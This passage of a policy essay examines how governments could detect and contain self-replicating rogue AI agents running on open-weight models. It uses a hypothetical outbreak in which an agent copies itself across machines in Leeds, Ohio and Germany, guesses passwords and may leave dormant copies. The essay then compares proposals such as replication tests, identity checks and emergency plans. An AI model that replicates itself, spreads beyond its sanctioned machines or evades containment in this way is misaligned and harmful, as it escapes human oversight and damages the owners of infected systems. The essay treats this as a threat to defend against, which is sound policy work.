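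A government could also blame the wrong party. RAND, an American research institute, ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else. Many thought existing capabilities would be inadequate, and wanted faster analysis and a detailed plan before any crisis. In the Leeds case, an analyst who found a Chinese model on a British computer might suspect a Chinese operation. But the model's origin would be almost no evidence of who launched the agent, and a unit with experience of such cases should be less likely to confuse the two.

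### The case against one

The most practical objection is that cyber defence already treats such an agent as malware and is right to do so. The architects need the intruder off their workstation whether or not it has an operator, and they can't tell from their logs whether it has one. A separate agency for rogue agents would waste time when speed matters most, because it would have to either take every attack that involved an agent, duplicating the work of existing agencies, or wait for someone else to identify the attacks that had no operator.

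This is a good argument against a separate agency with its own reporting line, but a much weaker one against giving the duty to a unit inside an agency that already receives these reports. The first hours of the response would be the same. The unit's own work would begin after the compromised machine had been cleaned and everyone else had closed the case.

Staffing a new unit is a harder problem. Skilled staff are scarce, CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, and anyone who proposes a unit has to explain why its staff shouldn't work instead on ransomware, which shuts hospitals every year. Nobody has documented a self-sustaining agent of this kind in the wild. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as a grave warning but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

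Suppose the unit costs $10 million a year. If an outbreak would do $1 billion of damage, the unit pays for itself by lowering the chance of one by one percentage point a year. If an outbreak would do only $100 million of damage, the unit has to lower the chance by ten points. Because there are no cases to count, nobody can say with confidence which of these is closer to the truth, and CISA might prevent more harm by spending the same $10 million on closing ordinary security holes.

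But a government could start by paying for only two or three people to collect reports, examine captured agents and maintain a plan, and agree in advance what evidence would justify more. Attackers are already using downloadable models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. The attack weakens the claim that such models matter only in laboratories, although it apparently had an operator and so isn't a case of a rogue agent.

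Supporters of open models worry that an agency that must stop rogue agents, but cannot recall weights or search private computers, might restrict the publication of new models because that is the one thing it can easily control. Such restrictions would affect universities, small companies and the defenders who use open models to find intruders. In July many technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, publicly asked the US government to leave open-weight AI unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of American frontier models.

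The worry is reasonable, since agencies tend to use whatever powers they have. A legislature can reduce it by giving the unit duties about outbreaks and no power over releases. In the Leeds case, the unit would need A's records and the owners' cooperation but nothing from B, and a developer of open models would have no new paperwork.

Together, the arguments support starting with a small, named unit inside an existing cyber agency rather than creating a new agency. The main reason for a unit is that nobody is currently required to do the follow-up, and the case for one doesn't depend on Amodei being right about swarms that take over the internet.

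### Tests before release

A compulsory replication test would come before any of the four tasks. The people who watch for outbreaks could use the result to learn which models to expect, and B could be held responsible if it skipped the test or ignored the result, but the test would not find any copies of the agent.

Anthropic has called for compulsory testing, though Amodei says he has "never advocated" for a ban on open weights. The news site Forkast objects that a company valued at about $965 billion can afford the tests much more easily than a small laboratory or a volunteer project. That is true of the long evaluations that frontier models go through, but a basic replication test would be cheaper, since Palisade ran its tests on processors that anyone can rent. A public institute such as AISI could also run the basic test for small developers.

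Lighter rules for small developers are good competition policy, but they put the least testing on the models that rogue agents are most likely to use. According to a post from inside Anthropic, archived by the newsletter The Code, the company deliberately makes proposals that favour smaller competitors. California's law exempts them from its fuller duties, and the testing that Anthropic has urged on the government is more rigorous for frontier models than for others.

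The word "frontier" adds to the problem, because the frontier moves. The House committees report that in September an American developer judged the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, to be comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had counted as too dangerous for general release. If a law applies only to the best models of the day, it can stop covering a model when better ones appear, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. A threshold set at a fixed level of ability would avoid this, but it would cover more models each year. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its comments on California's draft AI policy report that lawmakers need a way to update computing thresholds, because better algorithms and distillation may mean that models below a threshold deserve inclusion.

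Better enforcement against distillation might also slow the improvement of weaker models. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as the programmer Simon Willison notes, and the House committees want to penalize developers who illicitly extract abilities from American models. Neither measure would affect weights people have already downloaded.

### Checks on machines and agents

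Identity checks by cloud providers work well in the variation where the agent rents its servers. A provider that knows its customers can trace the account and refuse to reopen it under another name. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The proposal would also have made the companies report foreign customers who trained large models with dangerous potential, but that requirement wouldn't cover an agent that only runs a small model. Identity checks do cover agents built on weaker models, because they apply whatever model the customer runs, but they don't help with the workstation in Leeds, which the agent never rented.

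Identifiers for agents, such as those CAISI's standards initiative might produce, would make it harder for the copies in the Leeds case to open accounts or take payments. The copies could still send emails and guess passwords, and they might steal a legitimate agent's identifier, as criminals already steal keys to hosted models.

The House committees' recommendations include a group headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, all of which chose to use Chinese models. A company's list of the models it has chosen won't include one that an intruder installed. The list could still be useful, because an administrator who knows that the company runs no language models has good reason to suspect a 54-gigabyte file of weights (27 billion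 parameters at two bytes each). Published weights are also easier to recognise than malware that rewrites itself, unless the agent has compressed or altered them. The committees warn that people can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products.

Of the proposals before Congress, these come closest to addressing weaker models, but they distinguish models by country of origin. The committees also want more sharing of threat information, which would help against any agent, and a competitive American alternative to Chinese open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If it succeeded, the agent in Leeds might download an American model instead, which would leave the architects no better off.

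### Plans for an emergency

Researchers have proposed emergency plans for loss of control since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) examined how well the US government could detect such an event and prepare for it. RAND's most detailed contribution, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found that governments had no common framework for spotting loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied on developers' tests and monitoring, which are difficult when anyone can modify a model and run it unobserved.

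Their recommendations cover three of the four tasks. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition and warning signs. Governments would also track computing resources better and consider making incident reports compulsory. Developers would write and practise escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. Relying so heavily on developers is a weakness in the Leeds case, because B may have no means of carrying out even an excellent containment plan on somebody else's computer.

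The definition of an emergency matters just as much. Gruetzemacher's framework starts when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", so 300 infected machines would not qualify. Gruetzemacher chose that definition to concentrate on catastrophes. The framework also leaves out detection, which Gruetzemacher notes is far harder in the wild than in a laboratory. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, which leaves more room for small incidents. A plan for weaker agents has to start while an incident is still small, because that is when it can work with few resources.

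Gruetzemacher also points out that, at any scale, responders who relax containment before removing the threat have to start again, and that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. For Leeds, this means keeping watch for some weeks after the last known machine is clean.

China has gone further than most countries in writing emergency plans for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide's focus on services limits its use here, because B provides no service to the copies in Leeds, Ohio and Germany.

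### Legislation for frontier companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents attributed to it. The government could block releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

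Under these rules, A would have much more to do and B probably nothing. If A found evidence of the Leeds break-in in its records, and the incident counted as serious, A would have to disclose it, which could give investigators their first clue. But the duty would concern A's model, whose involvement ended on day 8.

Liability is the exception. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. That principle does not depend on a model's size. A court might find that B was careless to publish a model after seeing it copy itself in tests. The case would be difficult. The architects would have to prove that B's carelessness caused their loss, even though the agent could have used a rival's model, and then collect damages from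 a company in China.

Other drafts would give governments more power over releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models. The bill that Anthropic circulated privately would allow blocking only if a model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It would be very hard to show that one small open model, among dozens of similar ones, posed a threat on that scale.

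Both drafts would also override some state laws. This matters for weaker models because a state could otherwise act where Congress had not, for example by requiring replication tests for small models. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a governance proposal from OpenAI for specifying the override of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depended. Such a law could prevent states from acting years before the federal system worked. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

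### Promises between countries

Gruetzemacher doubts that any single country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed copies without violating other countries' sovereignty. Even the small outbreak in Leeds needs three governments to cooperate, and no proposal so far would guarantee that they do.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert from A could help detection by telling other signatories what to look for. But the Call sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, so the governments of both A and B are outside it. The White House separately took steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding about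 a Chinese model on foreign computers, but officials would be unlikely to use it for three infected machines.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could cover weak models as easily as strong ones, but so far there is only his request, which doesn't assign anyone a task.

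The proposals differ most in whether they would have helped in Leeds after day 8.

| Proposal | Does it reach weaker models? | Tasks it would assign or support |
|---|---|---|
| Replication tests before release | Only if the rule covers models behind the frontier | Prevention; makes developers answer for skipping tests |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Yes, if the agent rents its machines | Tracing and acting |
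| Identifiers for agents | Yes, where websites insist on them | Detecting and tracing |
| Somani and colleagues' emergency plans | In principle, but many duties fall on developers | Detecting, escalating and acting |
| House committees' recommendations | Yes, mainly for Chinese models | Detecting and sharing information |
| Amodei's outline | No, apart from ordinary liability | Detecting and answering, for frontier companies |
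| Paris Call | Its text sets no common risk limits | Detecting, through alerts |
| Guterres's framework | It could | None yet |

### The same outbreak with a lead unit

Suppose a small unit in Britain's NCSC had the duty to follow any outbreak of this kind until no copies were left, and the United States and Germany had similar units. On day 9, the architects' computer contractor finds a large file of weights that nobody in the office installed. He calls the NCSC's usual number, and the unit asks him to copy the disk before he wipes it.

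The unit finds the key to A's service that evening. A looks up the closed account and identifies the machines in Ohio and Germany, and the American and German units call the machines' owners. By day 12 all three machines are clean and have new passwords. The units then watch their decoy servers for a month in case there is a fourth copy that A's records don't show.

This takes a few people a few days and requires no new power over B, but the rules must let A share the records quickly, because a formal request from a British court to an American company can take months. The contractor must also notice the file. If he doesn't, the unit may not learn of the agent until it attacks a decoy, and by then there could be hundreds of copies, some in countries that have no such unit.
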